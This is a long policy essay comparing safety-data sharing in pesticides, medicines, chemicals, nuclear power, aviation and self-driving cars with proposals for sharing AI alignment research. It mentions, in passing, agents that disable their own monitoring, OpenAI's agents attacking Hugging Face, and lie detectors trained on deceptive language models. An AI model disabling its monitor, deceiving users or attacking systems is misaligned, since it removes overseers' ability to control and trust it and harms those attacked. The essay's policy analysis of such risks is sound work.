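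Two companies took the EMA to court to stop it from releasing their reports. Their cases concerned requests under the European Union's general law on access to documents, not Policy 0070, but they raised the same question about secrecy. Another drug company had asked for the report on a trial of Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, and PTC wanted to withhold all of it. Intervet, part of the drug company MSD, objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

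In January 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled against both companies. It refused to presume that such reports were confidential as a whole. A company has to identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how, and the risk has to be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. The EMA had already blacked out some details of PTC's report, such as batch numbers and laboratory methods. xAI lost the first stage of its case in California for much the same reason.

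The biggest interruption to Policy 0070 came from a staff shortage, not from trade secrets. The EMA lost staff when Britain's departure from the European Union forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It suspended the policy in 2018, made an exception for Covid-19 medicines in 2020, and restarted in September 2023, at first only for medicines with new active substances. The shortage stopped most publication for about five years, while companies had spent years in court without stopping the release of reports. An alignment programme that had to review redactions in hundreds of technical reports could easily run short of staff too.

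### Chemicals: sharing tests and costs

In the European Union, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The law, REACH, has applied since 2007 on the principle of "no data, no market". It goes further than FIFRA because companies that register the same chemical must normally submit its hazard data together.

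One company, the lead registrant, submits the shared file. Each of the others submits its own details, such as how much it makes, so it needn't show them to competitors. A company can also submit some hazard data separately if sharing would be disproportionately expensive, if sharing would reveal commercially sensitive information and cause it substantial harm, or if it disagrees with the choice of studies.

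The rules are strictest for tests on vertebrate animals. Companies may not repeat a test that has already been done. They must ask the owner for the data, and the owner must share them in return for part of the cost, calculated in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way". Since 2016 owners have had to itemise their costs, and a newcomer pays only for the data it needs for its own registration.

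Suppose three companies have each paid €100,000 for a €300,000 study, and a fourth then needs it. If the four share the cost equally, the newcomer pays €75,000, and each of the first three gets €25,000 back. Unlike PPG, the newcomer pays nothing extra for entering the market sooner.

If the companies can't agree, ECHA looks at whether each made every effort to reach a deal. It can let a newcomer that negotiated properly refer to the disputed animal tests, and leave the owner to claim a share of the cost from the newcomer in a national court. This gives the owner a reason to negotiate, because it may otherwise lose control of the data before it is paid.

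ECHA publishes most of the results about a chemical's hazards. It normally keeps secret the full composition of mixtures, the exact quantities each company makes, and who supplies whom. Competitors can therefore learn about a chemical's hazards without learning much about the business of the company that sells it.

Companies registered more than 20,000 chemicals, but in 2018 ECHA found that about three-quarters of the files it checked in detail lacked important safety information. ECHA tends to choose files that look weak, so the proportion among all files was probably lower. To spare animals, the law lets companies predict a chemical's effects from tests on a similar one, but they often did so without showing that the two were similar enough.

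The procedure made this easy. In the early years, software did most of the checking before ECHA issued a registration number, and it could detect whether a company had filled in a section but not whether the contents were convincing. ECHA could later demand the missing data, but by then the company was already selling the chemical, and ECHA depended on national authorities to punish companies that didn't supply the data. An AI developer could just as easily submit a safety report that filled in every section without answering any of the difficult questions.

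### What made firms comply

The four duties differ mainly in what a firm loses by refusing and what it gets for its data.

| Duty | What a firm risks by refusing | What protects or pays it | Where the system fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide tests under FIFRA | Its registration | Exclusive use, then compensation | Years of lawsuits and unpredictable awards |
| Trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov | Fines, none of them found so far | Delay for unapproved products | Results missing for about three trials in ten |
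| Clinical reports under Policy 0070 | Approval of the medicine, if it withholds the reports from the EMA | Redactions, and limits on use by rivals | About five years of mostly suspended publication |
| Hazard data under REACH | The right to make or import the chemical | A share of the costs | Poor-quality files |

Drug companies make the best comparison, because they face both strong and weak incentives to disclose data. They send regulators enormous amounts of confidential data when they want approval to sell a medicine, but after a trial they may miss the deadline for filling in a much shorter public form. The more likely reason is that approval earns a company money, while nobody has fined it for ignoring the form. Secrecy is a less likely reason, since the approval file contains far more secrets.

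Approval is still a crude incentive for firms to share data. Companies submitted their files under REACH, but the poor quality of many files suggests that they supplied only what they needed to get a registration number. A public body gets good data only if someone able to judge the data reads them while the firm still wants something from that body.

Payment seems to have affected how hard pesticide companies fought over sharing data more than whether they shared it. Mobay and Monsanto objected to a system that offered them compensation, but kept submitting data after they lost. Equal treatment probably helped too. Every company selling the same pesticide or chemical needs the same kinds of evidence, so none gains by being the least open.

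### How much of this carries over to AI

An AI developer can fairly object that pesticide and drug companies give up much less than they appear to. A drug company has usually patented its medicine, so a rival would gain nothing by copying the formula from a trial report while the patent lasted. Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped write the 1978 pesticide rules, explained that exclusive use would mostly cover chemicals that companies could patent anyway. AI developers depend much more on secrecy. Even if one patented a training method, it would struggle to prove that a competitor had used it, because training happens on the competitor's own computers.

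Training methods are also hard to separate from the evidence about them. A weedkiller maker can put the recipe in a confidential attachment and publish the study of its effects on fish. If an AI developer withheld the details of a new way of training models to be honest, it might have little left to publish except a claim that the method worked. Incident reports fit the comparison better, since pesticide companies already have to report harmful effects to the EPA.

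Data compensation would also be difficult to copy, because no two AI models are the same in the way that two firms' pesticides can be. PPG's butylate was the same chemical as Stauffer's, so the EPA could learn about both from Stauffer's tests. If Anthropic showed that Claude didn't sabotage its users' code, Google couldn't cite the result as evidence about Gemini. Google might want the test Anthropic used, or the method that made Claude safe, but it could use a published method without applying to anyone. The EPA knows that Griffin used 118 of Cheminova's studies because Griffin had to list them, but nobody keeps such a list for AI.

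A licensing system could create one by making each developer name the safety methods it relied on before it released a model. But most AI models need no licence. The European Union can order a general-purpose model off the market but doesn't approve models before release, and pre-release testing in the United States is voluntary. A developer that refuses to share its alignment research can therefore usually keep selling. Griffin could not have counted on being able to do so if it had refused to offer Cheminova anything.

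The periods of protection would have to be far shorter too. Ten years of exclusive use suits a pesticide that farmers may buy for decades, but OpenAI had begun to replace the models in its 2025 exchange with Anthropic before the results came out. Six months of secrecy might protect most of a training method's commercial value. If arbitration over the price took eighteen months, many of the models that used the method would be replaced before it ended.

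The rule on defensive data may be the easiest to adapt, because it doesn't require any company to give up a competitive advantage. When the EPA finds a new reason to worry about a pesticide, the companies selling it can share the cost of one set of tests. If a government wanted a test for whether AI agents can disable their own monitoring, it could similarly divide the cost among the developers whose agents it would examine. Five developers would each pay $2 million for a $10 million test, and none of them would have owned it beforehand.

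## Nuclear power, aviation and vehicles: safety bodies shared by competitors

Pesticide and chemical makers share safety data because they can't sell their products without it. Competitors in nuclear power and aviation go further and report their mistakes to a common body, including many the law doesn't require them to report. Car makers have shared the cost of research into the harm their products do. A regulator backs each arrangement but leaves much of the work to others, so these bodies resemble what AI developers might volunteer for more than a licensing system does.

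### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators avoided serious damage, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island. By the end of 1979, US electric utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to make sure that such lessons reached every plant.

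INPO is a nonprofit funded by its members. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO gives its report to the utility but doesn't make it public. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Nieh knows the process well but isn't neutral, because he was working at INPO on loan when Trump nominated him to the NRC (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

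INPO relies heavily on embarrassment because it can't fine or close a plant. At its annual conference, the utilities' chief executives meet in a closed session and see a ranking from best to worst performer, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A poor grade may be harder for an executive to accept in front of the other chief executives than in a private report.

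The best-known account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book based on well over a hundred interviews. The title refers to the executives' belief that an accident at the worst plant could end the whole industry. Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation. The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, because most had local monopolies in 1979. A company in Ohio didn't gain customers when one in Pennsylvania did badly.

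The companies also had money at stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho describes a looser link, in which insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The owners already shared this liability before 1979, but they set up INPO only after that year's accident at Three Mile Island.

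Peer pressure has worked best when backed by the NRC. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was to blame, and the company's chief executive and president both left in 1988.

The NRC and INPO also divide some of the work. A former NRC official told Camacho that the NRC has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. Reducing inspections is risky if companies listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC.

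INPO voluntarily gave the NRC reports on incidents at plants, on condition that the agency kept them private. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for copies. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC refuse, because INPO had volunteered the reports and did not customarily release them to the public. The court worried that companies would stop volunteering information if the government couldn't keep it confidential. An alignment programme could make the same argument for keeping incident reports confidential. The drawback of this secrecy is that people living near a nuclear plant can't find out its INPO grade.

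### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980, and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Sudden automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year to fewer than one. Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with part of both improvements. Avoiding shutdowns saves members money. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million, which makes safety much easier to justify to a board of directors.

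Some critics credit others for the industry's safety improvements, and some doubt that it improved so much. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in individual plants, and to the tougher regulation that followed the accident. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at 62 or more plants. The NRC had officially resolved some of these issues as early as 1978. POGO was criticising the NRC, but all the plants it described were also supposed to be following INPO's advice.

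INPO and the tougher rules arrived together and covered every plant, so there are no plants without INPO for comparison. Neither prevented a serious lapse at Davis-Besse, where in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

INPO now has trouble attracting newcomers. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it couldn't commit fully until it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO had 11 suppliers in its programme and confidentiality agreements with seven more, so the start-ups haven't rejected it outright. But their designs are untested, they are competing for investors and customers, and they have never owned a plant that they could lose.

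### Aviation reports without names

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but United warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had no power over pilots. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System.

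A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. Analysts may phone the pilot with questions before they remove names and other identifying details. They also return a dated slip to the pilot as proof of reporting. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the mistake was accidental, and the pilot has had no other violation in five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

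NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one. The reports are good for finding hazards but poor for measuring how common they are. A pilot has more reason to report a mistake that an air traffic controller noticed than one that nobody else saw, so a rise in reports may mean only that controllers are watching more closely.

NASA's system protects individuals without needing their employer's consent. AI developers have nothing similar. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, an employee outside the approved group can't have a substantive conversation with the evaluators unless OpenAI is involved. Airlines might have put similar limits on pilots if they had written NASA's rules.

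Since 2007, airlines have also pooled their own data, sending records from routine flights and staff reports to a programme that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs for the FAA. MITRE can look for a runway where many airlines' planes come in too steeply, a problem that a single airline might miss in its own data. Each airline can compare itself with the industry but can't see a named rival's figures. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data to punish anyone, and federal law largely exempts such voluntary submissions from public records requests.

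### Counting crashes that didn't happen

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions have worked together since the late 1990s, decides what to do about the hazards. Members pay for their own staff's time and for the changes they adopt. The team first studied past accidents, estimated how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk, and picked the best. The team can't compel an airline to adopt a remedy, but the FAA can.

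The team aimed to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80 per cent in ten years. It reports that the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but attributes this to its own work together with new aircraft, regulations and other measures. Their effects are hard to separate. For example, equipment that warns pilots they are about to fly into the ground was one of the team's first priorities, and the FAA made it compulsory on airliners by 2005. The team, the FAA and the equipment's inventor could therefore all claim credit for the lives it saved.

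Chance makes short periods misleading as well. If fatal crashes happen at random and average one every two years, the chance of three years without one is about 22 per cent, even if nothing has improved. A longer record is more convincing. From February 2009 to January 2025 no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash, although accidents in 2018 and 2019 each killed one passenger.

A regional jet and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, searched data that officials and airlines had already collected and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other near the airport. Pooling information makes it possible to spot a danger, but a safety body also has to make someone responsible for looking and acting.

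### The Health Effects Institute

INPO and the aviation bodies mostly share information about failures. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston pays for research, which makes it a closer model for a public alignment programme. The EPA and vehicle manufacturers founded it in 1980, after Congress made the manufacturers responsible for showing that their emission controls didn't create new health risks. Each side distrusted studies that the other paid for. The EPA has usually provided about half of the core budget, and the manufacturers have split the rest in proportion to their sales.

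Neither the EPA nor the companies control the institute's research. Its directors have no ties to the funders, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired. The EPA and the companies can suggest topics, but a committee of independent scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which has no part in that choice, reviews the results and publishes its own commentary with each report. HEI publishes findings whether or not its sponsors like them, and it doesn't recommend policies. The UK's Alignment Project separates selection from funding less strictly, because it lets funders score applications by their own criteria.

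HEI's hardest test concerned Harvard's Six Cities study of air pollution, published in 1993. Researchers had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this finding when it proposed limits on fine particles, and companies that faced large costs demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

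In 1997 Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI appointed a panel to oversee it and held a competition to choose the team, which was led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team got the confidential records, checked a sample of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the calculations, getting 28 per cent instead of the original 26. It then tried other statistical methods and other possible explanations. In 2000 it reported that the link between particles and deaths remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. The team also reanalysed a larger study and found that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths as well.

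Tiered disclosure worked about as well here as anyone could hope. The participants kept their privacy, and people chosen by neither Harvard nor the car makers checked the work for readers who would never see the records. HEI answered the accusation that the researchers had made calculation errors, but the political argument continued. In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose raw data were not available, though a court struck it down within weeks.

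By contrast, Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW set up their own research group in Europe with the parts supplier Bosch. In 2014 the group had an American laboratory expose monkeys to exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen. The car turned out to contain software that cut its emissions during tests, and the results were of little use to anyone. The companies apologised when the experiment became public in 2018.

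However, HEI has never needed the companies' most valuable secrets. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust emissions, and the confidential data in the Six Cities dispute belonged to a university. An alignment institute could similarly test models already on sale, for example to see whether they deceive their users. But to learn why a model deceives people, the institute's researchers would need its training records, and no car maker ever had to give HEI anything comparable.

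### Why automated-vehicle firms keep crash data

Firms developing self-driving cars have obvious reason to share data on crashes and near misses, since one company's crash could be a test case for all the others. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied why they rarely do. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with such data, for 50 to 90 minutes each.

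The interviewees didn't dispute the benefits. One complained that automated cars from many companies were driving round the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. They also thought the usual obstacles could be overcome. For example, most already protected privacy by blurring faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes just an excuse.

The main objection was that the data would reveal how a company works. A collection of dangerous moments shows what the company considers dangerous, how it organises its machine learning and where its system fails. One engineer's team had learned to look for a person lying on the ground, because that is often how a collision with a cyclist ends. Another interviewee's data came partly from prototypes and sensors the company had never released. Some recordings also raise the question of who was legally to blame.

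Preparing the data is expensive too. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label it. One interviewee called the data "the new gold". The interviewees had come to see the labelled data as property, even though they accepted that road safety was a public good.

Some of them were more willing to cooperate if each company kept its own data. In federated learning, each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on only the changes to the model, so the others benefit without seeing its recordings. Several would also have preferred to share with universities, because universities aren't competitors and working with them could improve a company's reputation.

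Twelve people can't represent a whole industry, and Sandhaus and colleagues found them through personal contacts. People who agree to discuss secrecy are probably less secretive than their peers, so the real reluctance may be greater.

### The crash-reporting order

In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency has amended the order several times, partly to meet companies' concerns, as *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) explained after one revision. The version in force since June 2025 lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the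 written description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that researchers may need that description to understand what happened.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of fully automated vehicles to use this exception to black out every description, Electrek reports, while competitors such as Waymo and Zoox let the public read theirs. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 crash descriptions. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. But in at least two, a remote operator was driving, including one who steered the car over a kerb and into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

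Trade secrets are a weak explanation for Tesla's silence, since its rivals had published the same kind of description without obvious harm. Embarrassment about the remote operators is a better explanation, though it would hardly justify hiding the other crashes, which mostly made Tesla look good. The change did not cover everything. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla had redacted the reasons two of its cars were standing still in live traffic lanes, with driver assistance on, when fatal crashes happened.

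Tesla has also been slow to report crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. In a separate submission to the agency, Tesla asked for secrecy "in perpetuity", partly because some documents contained vehicle identification numbers that could identify people, though the numbers could have been blacked out.

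Tesla had hoped the order would be scrapped entirely. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a December 2024 Reuters report that Tesla "despises" the rule and considers the data misleading. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported, but it also had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more data from them, so accurate reporting could make it look worse than a company that collected less data about its crashes. Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order, but his administration kept it in an amended form.

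Hiding a crash can hurt a company more than reporting it. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving business, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits, NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. The fine was the smallest part of the damage, although Cruise also had other problems, including heavy losses.

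The companies may share more when they can influence the rules. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium in which companies and experts will gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Sandhaus and colleagues had pointed out that companies have a selfish reason to help shape the standards used to judge them. It is too early to know how much data the companies will contribute.

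### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

These cases suggest three conditions for pooling: an accident at one firm hurts the others, the firms do not compete on safety, and a regulator can step in if they fail.

| Arrangement | Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Do they compete on safety? | Who can step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Hardly, among the original utilities | The NRC, which can shut a plant |
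| Aviation pooling | Yes, though it hurts the airline involved most | Very little | The FAA, which can ground an airline |
| Health Effects Institute | Partly, because all makers face the same emission rules | Not on the health research | The EPA, which sets those rules |
| Automated-vehicle crash data | Partly | Yes, because safety sells the product | NHTSA, which can demand reports and order recalls |

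Self-driving firms share little beyond what their regulator demands, even though it has real powers. The threat of regulatory action is therefore not enough to make firms share more when they see safety as the way to beat each other.

AI developers meet the first condition for some kinds of accident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of several rival firms publicly supported an industry-wide slowdown, which suggests they expected the trouble to spread beyond OpenAI. But California sued only OpenAI, and a customer tired of one chatbot's mistakes can switch to another within minutes. Developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, though a law could create one by making them share the cost of each other's worst accidents. In the earlier worked example, if the firm lost 200 instead of 100 from a rival's accident, sharing would need to reduce the risk by only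 7.5 percentage points, instead of 15, to be worthwhile. Such a law would also give the big developers a reason to keep risky newcomers out of the market.

The second condition is the weakest. Business customers pay for reliable models, and the methods that make a model reliable often also make it useful. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats the crash-data study as an example of safety hoarding, but suggests that self-driving firms may have felt pressure to hoard earlier than AI developers. Buyers already worry about unsafe cars, and a company can't put an automated car on the road until it has shown that the car is safe. AI developers mostly don't have to show that a model is safe before they sell it.

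If the comparison holds, a licensing law could make AI developers more secretive towards each other, because a method for passing the safety test would become a way to get to market first. Rivals might then see less of each other's evidence, even though the regulator would see more. A government that also wanted developers to share evidence with each other would have to make this a condition of the licence, as Congress did for pesticides.

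Developers compete much less over news of attacks and near misses. A report that an agent disabled its monitor can warn other firms without revealing how the agent's developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already covers some of this information, and a system like NASA's could collect more from the people who saw what happened. The body receiving the reports would need to have no power to punish the engineers who sent them, and the engineers' employers would have to give up the right to know who had sent a report.

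The third condition depends on where the developer sells. The European Union can ultimately order a model off the market, but no American federal agency has general power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous one. INPO's members knew that the NRC could close a plant that ignored their colleagues' advice. In the United States, if an AI developer ignored a similar warning from its competitors, they could exclude it from their meetings, but it could continue selling.

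## Proposed terms for sharing without giving up trade secrets

An American programme that can't keep a model off the market has to offer terms developers will accept, or persuade a legislature to impose terms on them. Most of the proposed terms involve tiered disclosure. A firm will care about how much each reader sees, and probably just as much about who makes that decision.

### A ladder of disclosure

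*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out four levels of release:

- Level 0: researchers publish their code, tests and overall results, and their data where the law allows.
- Level 1: they publish the same material without the weights, prompts or details of attacks that would reveal too much, and record why they removed them.
- Level 2: they show sensitive material to vetted outsiders, who try to reproduce or break the result.
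- Level 3: they announce at once that they are holding something back, and release it when the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists.

The evidence a firm must provide depends on what it claims. If it shares an early idea, it only has to label the guesswork, list the uncertainties and declare any conflicts of interest. If it uses a finding to justify releasing a model, it must provide a full record and have the finding independently checked.

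A committee decides what to withhold. It consists of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. A firm may replace the expert with its own safety team when the subject is proprietary, though important safety claims still need a named outsider. The members sign a public log that lists the kinds of material withheld and when they will reconsider. Critics can appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members must be new.

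The main burdens on a firm are preparing the files, paying for checks and giving outsiders a vote on its secrets. The paper acknowledges that a firm doing this alone would take on burdens its rivals avoided. Firms would probably adopt the four levels readily but want to choose between them without a committee. They might also play down their claims to avoid independent checks. The paper proposes choosing which claims to check by lottery, but it would include only safety claims and claims used to justify a release or a policy, so a firm could keep a finding out by calling it ordinary research.

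The scheme is weakest on trade secrets. It is supposed to cover both dangerous information and commercial confidentiality, but the questions on the committee's form cover only danger: who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, what would reduce it, which level applies and when to reconsider. The answers don't help to decide whether a training method is a genuine trade secret, or when a firm should release a method that was never dangerous. The form would also need questions about what a rival would gain from the material, and for how long.

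There is some evidence that alignment research needs more checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim. The scheme's author judged all ten papers himself, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nobody has yet tested whether the ladder would help.

### What rivals already know

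Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. Suppose all five leading developers use much the same method to stop their models from claiming to have finished work they haven't done. Publishing it would help universities and regulators without giving any of the five an advantage over the others, although a smaller or foreign developer might catch up a little.

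Firms would probably accept the principle but argue about every example, because none of them can see what the others know. A public body could collect confidential descriptions from all five and publish only the methods that at least four had reported. The threshold would need to be high, because if a published method were used by only two firms, each would learn what the other was doing. A firm that disliked the arrangement could describe its methods so vaguely that they never matched anyone else's.

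The main objection to this proposal is that it leaves out new findings, which are often the ones other researchers most need. It would work best for standard practices that firms keep secret mostly out of habit.

### Bringing researchers to the evidence

Researchers can also study secret material without taking it away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that auditors work at the firm's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of the business so that none of them sees everything. The auditors would have access to the models, incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions. For some work, a researcher could instead send experiments to a model on the firm's computers and get back only the results.

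*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that supervising visitors could tie up a firm's own staff, and suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. Leading firms already give some form of supervised access to evaluators they have chosen. They would probably resist more if a public body accredited the researchers and firms couldn't turn them away.

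Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. In one experiment, they trained detectors to recognise when four publicly available language models were lying. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector had | Average score |
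|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no view inside the model | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer | 0.98 |

An internal layer is one stage of the calculation that turns a question into an answer. The useful layer was the last one before the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A firm could therefore limit access to internal layers quite tightly without ruining this kind of test. It could also offer many more transcripts instead of that access, which would make the test only slightly worse.

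Even with full access and plenty of data, the detectors scored only 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. In a separate experiment with small, simple models, auditors sometimes received the model's answer to a different input from the one they had sent. Auditors who saw only the final answers couldn't detect the switch at all, while those who saw inside the model did better. If a firm runs the tests and passes on the answers, the researcher has to trust that the firm ran the right tests.

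Secrecy also makes it harder for the researchers to think. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR describes preparing a report on the risks at four developers. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance, so they couldn't just ask a firm to describe its training in detail. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the answers. When more colleagues could join the discussion, they raised many points the small group had not considered.

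### The risk of theft

Suppose each organisation that holds a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 9.6 per cent with ten organisations and 39.5 per cent with fifty. These figures are illustrative, and a foreign intelligence service would look for the organisation with the weakest security, or for a researcher it could bribe or threaten, rather than choose a target at random.

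The damage from a leak depends on what is leaked. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. A list of failed experiments might save a rival months of work. A summary of how often a model misleads its users would be much less useful to a thief. It therefore makes sense to keep the weights on the firm's own machines and distribute the summary widely. The risk of theft is a good reason for a firm to refuse to share copies of its weights, but not to withhold the summary.

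Bommasani and colleagues think that firms could give a government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government kept it secure. That would be hard to do, because an agency that held detailed reports from every leading developer would be a better target for spies than any single firm. Officials could instead read the most sensitive files at the firm's office and take away only their notes.

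The firm could then alter a file after the officials had left. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a precaution that takes little effort: publishing a digital fingerprint of each important file, a short code calculated from its contents. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone changed the file, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains.

### Publishing after a delay

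A delay lets a firm profit from a method before sharing it. Suppose the advantage halves every three months as rivals catch up. A firm that kept the method secret for six months would earn 75 per cent of what it could by keeping it secret for ever, and one that waited a year would earn about 94 per cent. On these assumptions, a fixed one-year delay would cost firms very little, and they should find it much easier to accept than immediate publication. They would object more if the advantage lasted as long as RLHF's.

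The delay would harm rivals' customers if those rivals were making the same training mistake, because their models would go on misbehaving for another year. A programme could reduce this harm by requiring firms to issue a warning at once and letting them delay only the technical details.

Firms would probably prefer to publish when some condition is met, because they could argue that it hadn't been. The terms should instead set a fixed date, which is harder to dispute. They should also require the firm to keep the old model available for testing, since otherwise it might publish its evidence only after outsiders could no longer repeat the experiment.

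### What governments could offer in return

Public money could pay for checks that no firm wants to pay for. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that funders of safety research spend 5 to 10 per cent of their budgets on attempts to refute important findings. For the UK's £27 million Alignment Project, that would be £1.35 million to £2.7 million. Governments could also give computing power to outsiders who want to repeat an experiment. Offering it to developers would attract small firms more than leading ones, which already have far more than most governments could lend.

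Legal protection is probably worth more to a large developer than either. It can take two forms. The first, which firms would welcome less, protects outside researchers. Firms' terms of service often forbid safety testing, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and campaigners asked for a "safe harbor" for independent testing. Firms would lose some control over who examines their products, and those with something to hide would resist it.

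The second term protects the firm. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers might face less risk of liability if they meet common disclosure standards and let outsiders verify their claims. Firms would surely be interested after California's suit against OpenAI. But the public could give up some of its power to sue in return for documents that reveal very little. A government could guard against this by withholding the protection until an evaluator the firm hadn't chosen confirmed seeing the relevant records.

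Rivals that use a finding could also pay for it, as they do in the pesticide industry, but only if somebody could establish who had used it.

### Making nearly all research public

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed a much more radical plan. Under this Plan A, which Planned Obsolescence discusses, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, mainly through total research transparency. Anyone could see almost everything an AI researcher can see, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive material would stay secret.

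To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving each research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need more than eleven days to steal a one-terabyte model. The centre would also publish a record of everything sent.

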